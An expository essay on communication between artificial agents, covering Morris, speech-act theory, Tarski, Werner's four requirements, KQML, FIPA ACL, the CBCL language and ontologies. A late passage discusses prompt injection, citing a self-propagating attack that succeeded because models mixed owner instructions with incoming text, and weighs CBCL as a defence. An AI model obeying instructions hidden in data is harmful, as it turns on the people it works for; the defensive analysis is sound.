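# Syntax, semantics, pragmatics and dialogue competence in communication between artificial agents

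## What are the four layers, and where do they come from?

Agent communication is the field of computer science that studies messages between artificial agents, which are programs and robots that act somewhat independently of the people who built them. Agents that share a task or an environment form a multi-agent system, and to work together they need to be able to report facts, ask for help and settle who does what. Most of the field's basic concepts come from philosophers, logicians and linguists who were writing about people. Linguists divide the study of language into syntax (the form of expressions), semantics (their relation to the world) and pragmatics (their use), and designers of multi-agent systems adopted this division to describe what an agent needs in order to communicate. Werner (2025), in *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence*, lists a fourth requirement,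 dialogue competence, the ability to take part in a conversation beyond understanding its individual messages.

Take two robots on a building site. Robot A is inspecting a wall and finds that panel 7 is loose. Robot B is near the store. A sends B two lines in a small formal language, each of which gives the kind of act, the sender, the receiver and then the matter itself:

    inform(A, B, loose(panel-7))
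    request(A, B, fetch(B, bolt))

If B's software expects the receiver before the sender, it misreads A's message as one from B to A and discards it as its own, which is a failure of syntax. If the two robots agree on the order, but A counts panels from the left and B from the right, or B's parts catalogue lists door bolts under "bolt", then B can read the lines but connects them to the wrong things. This is a failure of semantics.

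Even if B parses the second line correctly and knows what its words refer to, it may still treat the line as information, as it does the first. It then adds to its record of the site that B fetches a bolt, leaves its list of jobs unchanged, and carries on sweeping. This is a failure of pragmatics in Werner's sense, because the message changed the wrong part of B. Finally, suppose B understands the request and drives to the store, where it finds bolts in two sizes. It needs to ask which one A wants. If B has no way to ask, or if A cannot connect the question with its earlier request, B guesses or stands still. The robots lack dialogue competence, even though no single message was faulty.

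A can hardly tell these cases apart from the wall, because either no bolt comes or the wrong one does. But the cases need quite different repairs, which is a good practical reason to separate the layers in a design. For example, a shared catalogue will not help a robot that treats requests as statements of fact. The theoretical case for separating them is weaker. McBurney and Parsons (2009), in *Dialogue Games for Agent Argumentation*, organise their account of agent dialogues by syntax, semantics and pragmatics, but admit that linguists find the division imprecise and contest it.

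### Morris on signs, objects and interpreters

The first three layers go back to the American philosopher Charles Morris, who wanted one theory that would serve linguists, logicians, psychologists and everyone else who studies signs. *Foundations of the Theory of Signs* (Morris, 1938) starts from the process by which something acts as a sign. In one example, a dog hears a certain sound and begins to behave as it does when it hunts chipmunks. The sound is the sign vehicle, the chipmunks are the designatum (what the sign refers to), and the dog is the interpreter. The hunting behaviour is the interpretant, the effect on the interpreter that makes the sound a sign.

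Morris studies this process one relation at a time. Semantics studies the relation of signs to the objects they apply to. Pragmatics studies the relation of signs to their interpreters. Syntactics, now usually called syntax, studies the formal relations of signs to each other. *Foundations of the Theory of Signs (1938)* (Jia, 2019) quotes a later page of Morris's book, which says that syntactics leaves aside both objects and interpreters. So for Morris the three are views of a single process, and each leaves something out. He leaves the syntactic relation out of his definition of a sign because a sign may stand alone, outside any system. For example, a beep that means "stand clear" has an object and an interpreter but hardly any syntax.

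Morris also says that every sign has a designatum, the kind of object it applies to, but may have no denotatum, an actual object of that kind. His example is someone who reaches into the icebox for an apple that is not there. Similarly, robot A's sensor may be faulty and panel 7 may be firm, but B can still understand A's report and act on it. An agent's semantics therefore has to give meaning to false messages as well as true ones.

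Treating a robot as an interpreter extends Morris's theory, though the extension is a fairly natural one. In discussing pragmatics, Morris writes that the interpreter of a sign is an organism, a passage Jia also quotes. Jia finds this too loose and would reserve the role for beings that can think in signs. He cites another critic, Jerzy Pelc, who requires a creature with awareness. On either reading, B is not an interpreter. But Morris's own working definition is broader. Something is a sign for an interpreter to the degree that the interpreter takes account of an object because the sign is present, and Morris adds that the general theory need not commit itself to any account of what "taking account" involves. A robot that drives to the store because of a message seems to meet that condition.

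### Austin and Searle on force and content

Morris's definitions do not explain why "panel 7 is loose" and "fetch a bolt" call for such different responses. Agent designers turned for an explanation to the theory of speech acts, which began with the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin. In *How To Do Things with Words*, Austin (1962) attacked the assumption that a statement always serves to describe something, truly or falsely. In the right circumstances, someone who says "I name this ship the *Queen Elizabeth*" while smashing a bottle against it is naming the ship, not describing the naming. Austin called such utterances performatives and held that they go wrong in ways other than by being false. For example, the speaker may not be the person appointed to name the ship. Similarly, a bet generally needs someone to take it, so A could not make a bet with B merely by sending a well-formed message.

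Austin then distinguished three things a speaker does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* describes them as saying anything at all (the locutionary act), saying it with a specific force, such as that of a question or a request (the illocutionary act), and bringing about further effects by saying it (the perlocutionary act). Robot A produces the line, thereby requests a bolt, and may get B to fetch one. Informing someone of a fact is also an act, which is why both of A's lines begin with the name of one.

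The American philosopher John Searle turned the idea into a formula. Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, from 1975, represents an utterance as

F(p)

where p is the propositional content and F is the illocutionary force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* illustrates this with a door. "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut" share one proposition, that the door is shut; the first sentence queries it, the second commands someone to make it true and the third asserts it. On the building site p might be "B fetches a bolt". A can request p, ask whether p, or inform a third robot that p. Neither half determines the other. From the bare fact that A has made a request nobody can work out what A wants, and the words "B fetches a bolt" do not settle whether A is asking for it or reporting it.

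Searle illustrates what force does with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down whatever he takes. At the exit the two lists are identical. But suppose the man took pork chops and both lists have bacon. The detective can correct the mistake by crossing out a word. The shopper cannot, because his purchases were supposed to fit his list, whereas the detective's list was supposed to fit the purchases. Searle calls this difference the direction of fit. If panel 7 turns out to be firm, A can correct the error by withdrawing its report. If B comes back with a nail, rewording the request won't help, and B has to go again.

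When B asks which size of bolt A needs, the p in the formula has no single proposition to stand for. A common remedy, described in the encyclopedia's entry on speech acts, is to treat the content of such a question as the set of its possible complete answers, here one proposition for each size in the store. This keeps the split between force and content, which designers of agent languages have adopted. McBurney and Parsons describe messages in KQML and FIPA ACL, two general-purpose languages for software agents, as having an outer layer for the type of act and an inner layer for the topic. The inner layer is the content, and designers usually call the outer layer the performative. Austin used that word more broadly, for a whole utterance.

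*A Formal Computational Semantics and Pragmatics of Speech Acts* (Werner, 1988) argues that the letter F explains very little. Searle sorts speech acts by their point (what the act is for), their direction of fit, the psychological state they express and their content. Werner objects that the points correspond one to one with the resulting classes, so giving the point of a directive only repeats that it is a directive. He also discards the psychological state. After the president declares war, a general may have to order his troops into it without wanting to, and the order keeps its meaning and effect. That leaves the direction of fit, but saying that a directive is meant to make the world match the words adds little to what everybody already meant by "directive".

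The example of the general is the weak step in this argument. Searle says explicitly that a speaker expresses the want even when he does not have it, so an unwilling general is not a counterexample. The complaint about the point of the act is harder to answer, because Searle and his co-author Daniel Vanderveken later adopted that point as an undefined primitive. Werner proposes to define force by the part of the receiver's mental state that the message is mainly meant to change, such as its picture of the world for an assertion and its plans for a request. He accepts the split between force and content, and points out that "Bring me a brick" and "You brought me a brick" may refer to the same action and still differ in force.

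### Tarski's two languages, and Werner's

Another borrowing comes from logic. Alfred Tarski, the Polish-American logician, wanted to define truth for formal languages and had to get round the liar paradox. If a language can talk about the truth of its own sentences, it can contain one that amounts to "this sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. His way out, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth* explains, was to speak only of truth in a given language and to place the word "true" in a different one. The language under discussion is the object language. The language in which the logician discusses it is the meta-language. With German as the object language and English as the meta-language, one can write:

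"Schnee ist weiß" is true in German if and only if snow is white.

The quoted sentence is in German, and everything around it is in English. The meta-language has to be richer than the object language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*, it should contain a copy of the object language, so that it can express whatever the object language can, and it must also be able to describe the object language's sentences and their syntax.

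Werner applies the distinction to multi-agent systems. The agents communicate in an agent object language. Their designer talks about the agents and their messages in a meta-language, which in practice includes the program itself. Werner separates the two because "it keeps the communication interface between the agents precise". He writes that programmers who fail to do so have trouble keeping the boundary between their program and the agents' language, mostly without noticing, and that the resulting design is hard to extend and maintain.

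The building site example illustrates his concern. Suppose one programmer writes the software for both robots and knows that B keeps its jobs in a list. The quickest way for A to get a bolt is to write "fetch bolt" directly into that list. This stops working if someone reorganises B's memory or brings in a robot from another manufacturer that stores its jobs differently. The message is a line of the designer's program, and only an agent with the same internal design as B could use it. B also has no chance to decline. If A sends a request in the agent object language instead, it only needs to know the language and doesn't need to know how B's memory is organised.

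The analogy with Tarski is loose. Tarski had to separate his languages to avoid a contradiction, whereas a programmer who mixes them risks only a mess. Werner supports even that claim with general experience of programming and cites no particular case. Keeping the languages separate is still plausible as a rule of good engineering.

Werner also departs from Tarski on where the semantics of a language belongs. Tarski placed the semantics of the object language in the meta-language, in which a logician states from outside what the formulas mean. Robots on a site have no logician to do this, so each has to interpret the messages for itself. Werner therefore places an "object semantics" and an "object pragmatics" inside every agent, separate from the designer's account of what the messages mean. Two agents can then attach different meanings to the same sentence, which a theory with a single semantics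 imposed from outside could not describe. His example, which is close to the one used here, is a group of robots that build a space station and speak a simplified natural language of commands, requests, reports and simple evaluations.

### Werner's four requirements

With these pieces in place Werner can say what a communicating agent A must have:

1. Syntax: an agent object language L, with rules that generate its sentences. A very few symbols may be enough, and at the other extreme L may be a natural language such as English.
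2. Object semantics, which relates the basic expressions and the sentences of L to situations in the agent's world.
3. Object pragmatics, which associates with each sentence α an operator Prag_A(α) that transforms the agent's present state into a new one.
4. Dialogue competence, which consists of linguistic protocols and strategies. The agent may form these dynamically from a repertoire.

Werner indexes the semantics and the pragmatics by agent, but not the language L. This means agents share a grammar, but each interprets it in its own way, so A and B can agree on every syntactic rule and still disagree about which panel is number 7.

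Werner describes dialogue competence in three short sentences, with no symbol or equation, and doesn't define "protocol" or "strategy". Usually, a dialogue protocol is a set of public rules about who may say what and when, and a dialogue strategy is an agent's way of choosing among the moves those rules permit. For example, a protocol might let B answer a request with an agreement, a refusal or a question, and B's strategy might be to ask a question if the store has two sizes of bolt. "Repertoire" is easier to interpret because, a few paragraphs earlier, Werner describes a plan repertoire as a stock of skill fragments that an agent can combine into a much larger range of plans while acting. He seems to have the same arrangement in mind for conversation.

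The list is probably much older than the essay that contains it. According to a note on the first page, Werner adapted the text from his 1996 chapter "Logical Foundations of Distributed Artificial Intelligence", and he traces his division into syntax, semantics and pragmatics to papers of 1988 and 1989. In the 2025 introduction, he criticizes current AI for relying implicitly on classical logic and cites ChatGPT and other language models as examples, but this criticism fitted the field of 1996 much better. The four requirements do not depend on it, since they don't specify how an agent is built.

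Werner remarks that his division is "different from the categorization made by Morris", but doesn't elaborate. They differ most on pragmatics, which Morris uses to cover everything about the relation between signs and those who interpret them, while Werner uses it only for how a sentence transforms the mental state of an agent that accepts it. Werner's sense is nearer to what Morris called the interpretant. His semantics is a little wider than Morris's in one respect, because it may relate language to representations of situations as well as to the situations themselves.

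Other writers on agents divide the layers differently. McBurney and Parsons, for example, assign whatever concerns the truth or falsity of an utterance to semantics and the rest of its meaning to pragmatics. They also warn that "semantics" has another sense in mathematical logic, where it means a relation between a formal language and a set of mathematical structures, called models. Each statement picks out the models in which it is true, and a statement that is true in all of them is logically true. A specification may therefore include "a formal semantics" that describes an agent language mathematically but leaves open how B is to find panel 7.

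## What must the syntax of an agent language supply?

Syntax has to let a receiver work out who sent a message, what kind of act it performs and what it is about. The two robots on the building site identified each of these parts by its position in the message, whereas the designers of KQML and FIPA ACL labelled them. Those designers also separated an outer wrapper from the inner content, and in most later work on agent languages, researchers either keep that split or dispute it.

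KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came out of the Knowledge Sharing Effort, which the US defence research agency DARPA set up around 1990 so that AI programs could share and reuse knowledge. *Specification of the KQML Agent-Communication Language plus example agent policies and architectures* (Finin, Weber and colleagues, 1993) sets out a draft grammar. It draws on two working systems, one connecting planning and scheduling programs and the other connecting engineers' design tools for software, circuits and sensors. The programs were written in several programming languages and represented knowledge in different ways, so a common language that prescribed both the programming language and the representation would probably have excluded most of them.

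FIPA, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, is an association of companies and universities. It specified its own agent communication language (ACL) in 1997 and made the message format a standard in 2002. According to *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages* (Labrou, Finin and Peng, 1999), FIPA began with a syntax like that of the programming language Prolog, then switched to KQML's to make it easier for existing systems to migrate. Messages in the two languages now look alike apart from the names of the performatives. The languages differ mainly in how they define the performatives' meanings, and FIPA's definitions refer to the agents' beliefs and intentions.

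### A wrapper and its content

In KQML, robot B's question about the size of the bolt might look like this:

    (ask-one
      :sender      robot-B
      :receiver    robot-A
      :reply-with  q17
      :language    Prolog
      :ontology    site-parts
      :content     "bolt_size(panel_7, Size)")

The whole message is a list in brackets, a notation KQML took from the programming language Lisp. The first item, `ask-one`, is the performative. It marks the message as a question that needs only one answer. To get every size that would fit, B would use `ask-all`.

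The rest of the list consists of labels, each followed by a value. `:sender` and `:receiver` label the robots' names, so B could put them in either order. `:reply-with` gives the question a tag, q17. A's answer, a `tell` message, repeats the tag after the label `:in-reply-to`, so B can match the answer to the question even if it has asked other robots questions in the meantime.

`:content` holds the question. `:language` shows that it is written in Prolog, where a capital letter marks an unknown, so A has to find a value of Size that makes the statement true. `:ontology` names the ontology, an explicit list of concepts and their relations that agents agree to use, from which terms such as "bolt_size" come.

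Labrou and colleagues sort such fields into three layers. The content layer holds only the content, the communication layer holds the sender, the receiver and the tag, and the message layer holds the performative, the content language and the ontology. FIPA's standard for message structure (2002) has thirteen fields, including one for the conversation's protocol and one for the latest time for a reply. Only the performative is mandatory. A sender may even leave out its name to stay anonymous.

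A program can then deliver the message without understanding the question. Finin, Fritzson and colleagues (1994), in *KQML as an Agent Communication Language*, report that every KQML implementation ignores the content except to find where it begins and ends. Routers, the programs that pass messages between agents, use only the wrapper. If B didn't know whom to ask, it could leave out the receiver, and a router could look for an agent that handles Prolog and the site-parts ontology. The same router would work equally well for a stock exchange or an airport. In one experiment on military transport, Finin and colleagues used KQML to link four programs that hadn't been built to work with others: a planner, a scheduler, a knowledge base and a program that reasons from past cases.

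### What the wrapper leaves open

A router can ignore the content, but robot A needs a Prolog parser to answer q17, and KQML deliberately does not require it to have one. Finin, Fritzson and colleagues (1994) note in *KQML*, a second report from the same year, that no language for representing information had won general acceptance and that many people thought it too early to choose one. They settled for a weaker condition, that two agents can communicate if they share a content language or can translate between their own.

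Choosing a content language later was not much easier. FIPA's *Content Languages Specifications* (2001) offered four: FIPA's own SL, CCL, the logic-based KIF and the web format RDF. For the European project Agentcities, Botelho, Willmott and colleagues compared five candidates and recommended KIF, FIPA's SL or both. FIPA ACL is also not quite as neutral about content as FIPA maintained. Labrou and colleagues point out that an agent needs some knowledge of SL to process certain performatives, including `request`.

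The wrapper can be extended too. KQML has about two dozen reserved performatives. An agent may support just one or two of them, and any community of agents may add others if it agrees on their meaning. FIPA allows extra fields if their names begin with "X-", and leaves their interpretation to whoever uses them. FIPA (2002) defines 22 communicative acts but requires every agent to implement only one, `not-understood`, so an agent could comply by giving that answer to every message. The act is still valuable when used properly, because the sender can add a reason, such as not recognising the ontology.

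According to Labrou and colleagues, different KQML implementations generally could not exchange messages by 1999. Syntax was only part of the cause. Research groups differed slightly in how they read the specification and named agents, but the main problem, which a stricter grammar would not have solved, was that they had nothing to gain from making their systems compatible.

Kearney (1997), in a proposal to FIPA from Sharp's European laboratory, argued that the existing languages had a well-defined syntax but that the meaning of their messages depended heavily on the application. He wanted each message to name the class of dialogue it belonged to, such as a voting session, and each class to have its own vocabulary. People would still have to write those vocabularies in advance. Agents could instead send each other new vocabulary while they are working, but then a message can change what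 its receiver will accept next, and someone has to make sure that the growing language stays easy to check.

### What a receiver can decide about a message

In formal language theory, a language is a set of strings and a grammar is a set of rules that generates them. The receiver of a message must first decide whether the message belongs to the set. How hard this is depends on the kind of rules in the grammar. Linguists and computer scientists arrange these kinds in a hierarchy that goes back to Noam Chomsky's work in the 1950s.

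| Class of language | What a program needs to recognise it | What the receiver can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | A fixed amount of memory | Whether the message is well formed, as long as it has no unlimited nesting |
| Deterministic context-free | A stack, with at most one possible next step | Whether the message is well formed, at any depth of nesting, in one pass |
| Context-free | A stack, and the freedom to try alternatives | Whether the message is well formed, though it may have more than one structure |
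| Unrestricted | A full computer | No method works for every message |

Regular languages suit messages with a fixed pattern, such as the two lines that A sent in its first exchange with B. They are too weak for KQML, because a KQML expression may be a list of other expressions. To advertise that it accepts subscriptions to a stream of answers, for example, an agent nests three messages, one inside another. A program with a fixed amount of memory can't match the brackets once the nesting is deep enough. With a stack, it can add an item at each opening bracket and remove one at each closing bracket, and the brackets match if the stack is empty at the end.

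Nesting can make a message ambiguous. Suppose the robots' grammar allows both "if P then X" and "if P then X else Y", and A sends "if panel 7 is loose then if the store is open then fetch a bolt else call a human". One robot's parser may attach "else" to the condition about the store, and another's to the condition about the panel. If the panel is loose and the store is shut, the first robot calls a human and the second does nothing. An attacker can exploit such a difference when one program checks a message and another acts on it. O'Connor (2026), in *CBCL*, cites attacks of this kind on X.509, the certificate system that browsers use to verify websites.

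O'Connor therefore recommends the deterministic context-free class, in which every language has at least one unambiguous grammar. Beyond this class, no general method can prove that two parsers accept the same messages. In the robots' case, a pair of brackets around each conditional would be enough to show which "if" each "else" belongs to.

At the most general level of the hierarchy, a receiver may be unable to decide even whether a message is valid. In a language where a message is valid only if the program inside it eventually stops, the receiver can run the program and accept the message once it stops. But if the program is still running after an hour, the receiver has no general way to tell whether to reject the message or keep waiting.

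The classes are only a rough guide to practical difficulty. For example, the KQML draft lets a sender put the length of a string in front of it, as in `#3"abc`. If lengths have no upper limit, the requirement that they be correct makes the language non-context-free, yet any program with a counter can check them.

A bigger problem is that O'Connor applies the hierarchy differently to existing protocols and to his own language. He rates KQML and FIPA ACL as at least context-free, because their content can be in any language. He rates MCP, a protocol that connects language models to tools, as unrestricted, because a message may lead an agent to run arbitrary code. These ratings cover everything that may happen once a message arrives, while the rating of his own language covers only reading a message and expanding it. By syntax alone, MCP's messages, which use the common data format JSON, are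 about as easy to parse as messages in his language.

### CBCL and its dialects

That language is CBCL, the Common Business Communication Language, named after a 1982 proposal by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. McCarthy wanted programs to be able to start out only ordering goods by stock number and later learn to ask about specifications and prices. O'Connor gives CBCL eight core performatives, including `tell`, `ask`, `reply`, `ok`, `error`, `hello` and `bye`, and a way for agents to add more.

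An agent adds performatives through a dialect, a named collection of performatives, each with a template for turning it into a core message. A dialect definition is itself a CBCL message in the same bracketed notation, so agents can send it to each other and read it with the parser they already have. One agent can ask another whether it supports a dialect, and teach it the dialect if it doesn't. In KQML, by contrast, people had to agree on a new performative outside the language.

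A dialect from a stranger could be dangerous to install, so the receiver first checks it against three rules:

1. **No recursion.** A template may not use its own performative, either directly or through another template. O'Connor's example is a performative called `bomb` that expands into two copies of itself. The rule also excludes a `ping` that expands into `pong` when `pong` expands into `ping`.
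2. **Resource bounds.** A dialect must declare limits, which may not exceed 64 levels of nesting, 8,192 characters of expanded text and one second of verification time.
3. **Core preserved.** A dialect may not redefine any of the eight core performatives. Otherwise an attacker could redefine `tell` so that an ordinary report deletes part of a database.

O'Connor illustrates the mechanism with a logistics dialect that contains one new performative, `track-shipment`. It takes a package number and, optionally, a route and a priority. Adapted to the building site, a robot that wants to know what has happened to a parcel of bolts would send:

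    (lang logistics
      (track-shipment "PKG-7" :route "depot->site"))

The parser reads `lang` and then `logistics`, which tells it which dialect to consult. It finds the template for `track-shipment` and matches the arguments, so the package is PKG-7 and the route runs from the depot to the site. The message gives no priority, and for this case the template supplies the value "normal". The program then puts the three values in their places and obtains a core message to the tracking service:

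    (tell @tracking-svc
      (shipment-request :package "PKG-7"
        :route "depot->site" :priority "normal")
      :domain logistics)

It does not expand the result again, so a template can only fill in blanks and choose among a finite number of alternatives, and expansion always ends.

The word `lang` also keeps the language deterministic as dialects accumulate. The union of two deterministic languages need not be deterministic, because a parser may have to guess which one it is reading. In CBCL the dialect's name comes first, so the parser never has to guess. The core language is deterministic and each new dialect preserves this, so the language stays deterministic however many dialects are installed. This requires the dialects on each agent to have different names, so an agent rejects a new dialect if its name is already in use with a different definition.

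O'Connor proved this in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. He also proved that the parser accepts exactly the messages the grammar allows. The largest group of the 176 theorems, 51, deals with writing messages out and reading them back in. Another 50 concern the deterministic class, and 23 concern the three rules. The proofs cover a mathematical model of CBCL and a small parser extracted from it. For practical use, O'Connor wrote a separate version of about 11,000 lines in the programming language Rust. He tested it against the extracted parser but did not prove it correct, so a mistake in it could still break the guarantees.

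The checks take very little time. On an Apple M4 chip, the Rust version processes a simple `tell` message in 386 nanoseconds and a dialect definition, including all three rules, in about a microsecond. Dialects spread by gossip, with each agent passing them on to others, and every receiver repeats the checks itself. In a simulation with 100 agents, a dialect reached all of them in about three rounds, although each transmission had only an 80% chance of success. The simulation took 2.6 milliseconds of computing time. Every agent in it could contact every other, so a sparser network could well need more rounds.

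O'Connor also lists what dialect templates cannot do: flatten a list nested to arbitrary depth, add up the items on an invoice, compute a checksum from the other fields of a message, or check that a reply belongs to the same conversation as an earlier message. The last restriction matters most for dialogue. A's programmer has to write code outside the dialect to let A connect B's question about bolts with A's request.

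### The case for open formats and natural language

A restricted language is safest when its designers know in advance what agents will need to communicate, but often they do not. In *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols*, Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025) criticize languages that offer a handful of message types, one for each major kind of speech act, as "inherently limited", because there may be as many sets of speech acts as there are multi-agent systems. They want designers to define messages for each application instead. In their example of a purchase, the messages are a request, a shipment and a payment.

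CBCL's dialects partly answer this objection. A community can introduce any performative, but each one has to expand into the eight that O'Connor chose. For example, a dialect can define `offer` as a `tell` with certain content. If a seller's offer creates an obligation to deliver once a buyer accepts it, that obligation has to come from something other than the expanded message.

Natural language is much more flexible. Suppose A finds that panel 7 is loose because the frame behind it has bent, and that a longer bolt would hold it for now but would block the door on the other side. An agent built on a language model can explain this in two sentences of English, and another such agent can act on them, though neither has met the problem before. With CBCL, someone would first have to define terms for bent frames and blocked doors, or fall back on putting the English sentences inside a `tell`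 message. O'Connor concedes that natural language and unrestricted JSON formats can be extended without limit.

He objects that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary natural-language message will cause harmful behaviour. That is true, but the difficulty lies in predicting what the agent will do with the message, not in the grammar. An agent that accepts any text has a very simple input language, since the set of all strings is regular. The same difficulty arises when an agent acts on a valid CBCL message.

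This matters for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a language model reads as data. O'Connor cites an experiment in which a self-propagating attack succeeded 64.5% of the time because the models could not distinguish their owner's instructions from other incoming text. He argues that CBCL addresses the cause because its syntax separates dialect definitions from ordinary content. This protects the parser, but the content of a `tell` message may be an English string, and if the receiver passes it to a language model, any instructions hidden in it still reach the model. CBCL is more convincing as a defence for ordinary programs, and for routine traffic between agents, such as orders and deliveries, where the same few kinds of message recur often enough to justify writing a dialect.

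O'Connor states the other limit of the approach: "CBCL guarantees syntactic safety but not semantic agreement." To narrow the gap, a dialect can include examples, each consisting of a message and its intended expansion. The receiver expands the message and compares its result with the intended one. This will expose a faulty template or an argument of the wrong type, but not a difference in what the words mean. For instance, the `track-shipment` message is a request, but it expands into a `tell`. A tracking service that files every `tell` as information would pass the test and never look for the parcel. Two services that do look for it may still disagree about whether "normal" priority means today or this week.

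## How do agents come to mean the same thing by the same word?

Semantics must map the expressions of a language to situations in the world. Robot B needs to map `panel-7` to a particular panel, and `loose(panel-7)` to the situation in which that panel moves when pushed. A message can't contain the whole mapping, since any explanation of a term consists of further terms. Werner adds that a symbol usually contains far less information than the thing it stands for, and that the receiver fills in the rest from what it has stored. For example, A's report fits on one line, and B gets the panel's position and size from its site plan. Each agent therefore needs its own mapping, and the mappings have to agree.

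### An agent's own semantics and the observer's

The designer of the building site has a mapping too. The manual may define panel 7 as the seventh from the left, and the designer uses "panel 7" in that sense with colleagues. But B follows its own software, so if the software counts from the right, `panel-7` leads B to a different panel. B's mapping is its object semantics. Werner calls the mapping of an observer, here the designer, a meta-semantics.

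He criticises the standard formal theories of meaning for merging the two. Tarski's semantics represents the world as a model consisting of a set of objects, their properties and relations, and a function Φ that makes each sentence true or false. Possible-world semantics adds further worlds to deal with sentences about what could be the case. Both theories use a single interpretation, supplied by an outsider who understands the language correctly.

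Suppose the wall has ten panels and only the seventh from the left is loose. A reports `loose(panel-7)`, which Φ makes true. B counts from the right, inspects the fourth panel from the left and reports that panel 7 is firm. With only one Φ, B's report is false, as if B had a faulty sensor. But the sensor works, and B has applied the term to a different panel. A theory with one global semantics can't distinguish a wrong belief from a different meaning, so it can't explain misunderstanding. The distinction matters in practice because recalibrating the sensor would not correct a difference in meaning.

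Werner concludes that such theories "could not explain misunderstanding", which is true if they use a single interpretation, but the mathematics allows more than one. A logician could write Φ_A and Φ_B, one function for each agent, which is much the same as Werner's own remedy of indexing the semantics by agent. He also lets the semantics change over time, because a newcomer to a group only partly understands its language at first and has to learn the rest. The observer is still necessary because A and B each have only their own mapping, so anyone who wants to state that they misunderstand each other has to describe both mappings in a third language.

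### Learning from labels on the same objects

Agents can't inspect each other's mappings either. Lemoisson, Cerri and Sallantin (2005), in *Conversational Interactions among Rational Agents*, illustrate what they can do instead with three frogs that look at the same coloured shapes. The frog gf1 sees shapes but no colours, and names them in English. The frog gf2 also sees only shapes, but names them in French. The frog rf sees only colours. Each frog sticks its labels on the objects, where the others can read them. With six objects, the result might be:

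| Object | Label from gf1 | Label from gf2 | Label from rf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red square | square | carré | red |
| 2. Green square | square | carré | green |
| 3. Blue square | square | carré | blue |
| 4. Red triangle | triangle | triangle | red |
| 5. Green triangle | triangle | triangle | green |
| 6. Blue triangle | triangle | triangle | blue |

gf1 can learn to understand gf2 just by counting which labels occur together. The label "carré" is on all three objects that gf1 calls "square" and on no others, so gf1 can enter "square = carré" in a dictionary. rf's label "red" is on one square and one triangle. If gf1 used "red" to guess an object's shape, it would be right half the time, which is no better than guessing without the label. More objects in the same mixture would not help. gf1 could memorise that objects 1 and 4 are "red", but it could not predict what rf will call object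 7. Mutual understanding is impossible in this case as long as the frogs have only the labels, though Lemoisson and colleagues say only that it is "much more difficult".

A badly chosen set of objects can also mislead the frogs. If they see only objects 1, 5 and 6, "red" and "square" apply to exactly the same things, and gf1 would treat the words as synonyms until it saw a red triangle. The entry for "carré" could in principle be wrong for the same reason, because co-occurrence only shows that two words have applied to the same things so far. The frogs' classes may also change. Lemoisson and colleagues separate classifying, which an agent does privately, from naming, which makes its classes visible to others. If gf1 later divides its squares into little and large ones, the dictionary needs revising even though the objects are the same.

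Real perception lies between these extremes. *Lexical Consensus* (Vera, 2026) measured how much it limits the words an agent can learn. Simple learning programs received images through a fixed vision model and learned invented words from Lewis Carroll, such as "slithy" and "vorpal". After seeing five examples of each word, they had to choose which of three words fit each new image. When a word stood for one ordinary category, such as frogs, a typical program was right 94% of the time. Accuracy fell to 85% for words that covered two similar-looking categories and to 53% for words that covered two very different ones. Vera describes 53% as approaching chance, though chance would be 33%.

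In a further test with 100 pairs of categories, accuracy depended on how similarly the vision model represented the two categories. How closely they were related in a dictionary-like classification made no measurable difference. When several programs learned the same words from different examples, they agreed mainly because they shared a vision model, and feedback from each other added little.

### Agreeing on an ontology in advance

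Engineers can avoid much of this guesswork by fixing the vocabulary before the agents communicate. *Toward Principles for the Design of Ontologies Used for Knowledge Sharing* (Gruber, 1993) defines an ontology as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization". A conceptualization is the set of objects, concepts and relations that someone assumes to exist in an area of interest. In practice, an ontology pairs each term with an explanation for human readers and with logical axioms that restrict how programs may interpret it.

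An agent is committed to an ontology as long as its visible actions are consistent with the definitions, so agents with quite different internal designs can share one. Gruber describes the commitment as a guarantee of "consistency, but not completeness". B must use "bolt" as the ontology defines it, but need not be able to answer every question about bolts.

Gruber's main example is the physical quantity, such as a length of 3 metres. A first draft defines it as a number, in a particular computer format, together with one of seven standard units. Gruber rejects the format because it concerns how a machine stores numbers, which is irrelevant to lengths. He rejects the list of units because engineers elsewhere may use others. The revised version allows any real number and lets people add units without changing the definition. On the building site, such a definition would prevent A from sending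 a bolt size of "8" in millimetres to a robot that expects sixteenths of an inch. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), on current agent protocols, makes similar recommendations for its "semantic layer", including explicit units, time zones and stable identifiers for concepts.

Naming an ontology doesn't make an agent understand it. The `:ontology` field in B's question to A contained only the name "site-parts", and what such a name refers to varies a great deal. Gruber's later *definition of ontology* includes even textual glossaries. A programmer has to read the glossary and write software to match, and two programmers may interpret it differently.

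Logical axioms are stricter, but they mostly relate terms to other terms. Suppose the site's ontology contains two axioms: every panel has exactly one number, and neighbouring panels have consecutive numbers. Both axioms are true whether a robot counts from the left or from the right. To rule out one direction, the ontology needs a link to something outside the numbering, for example that panel 1 is next to the door, and both robots have to recognise the door.

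Gruber recommends making as few claims about the world as the agents' task allows, so that more agents can adopt the ontology and extend it in their own way. Fewer claims also leave more interpretations open, but he argues that designers can still keep meanings precise by including few terms and defining each one tightly. That is good advice for terms the designers foresee, but it does not help two robots that come across something new.

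### Negotiating definitions at run time

Reed, Norman and Jennings (2002), in *Negotiating the Semantics of Agent Communication Languages*, propose that agents agree on definitions while they are running, a process they call semantic fixing. They apply it to performatives, which existing languages define differently. To assert p with FIPA's `inform`, the sender must believe p, and the intended result is that the receiver believes it too. KQML's `tell` also requires the sender to believe p, but the receiver only has to conclude that the sender believes it. In KAoS, another agent system, the sender need not believe p. According to Reed and colleagues, an agent using FIPA's or KQML's messages can also commit itself to something it has no permission to do, whereas an agent using KAoS can't.

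Reed and colleagues consider none of these definitions wrong. A close-knit team can save time by believing every assertion, while strangers should be more careful. They therefore let a group choose by vote:

1. An agent broadcasts that it wants to start, together with the order in which members will hold the casting vote.
2. Members broadcast the definitions they would like.
3. The group adopts the definition that most members suggested. If there is a tie, the holder of the casting vote decides.
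4. The casting vote passes to the next member, and another round begins.

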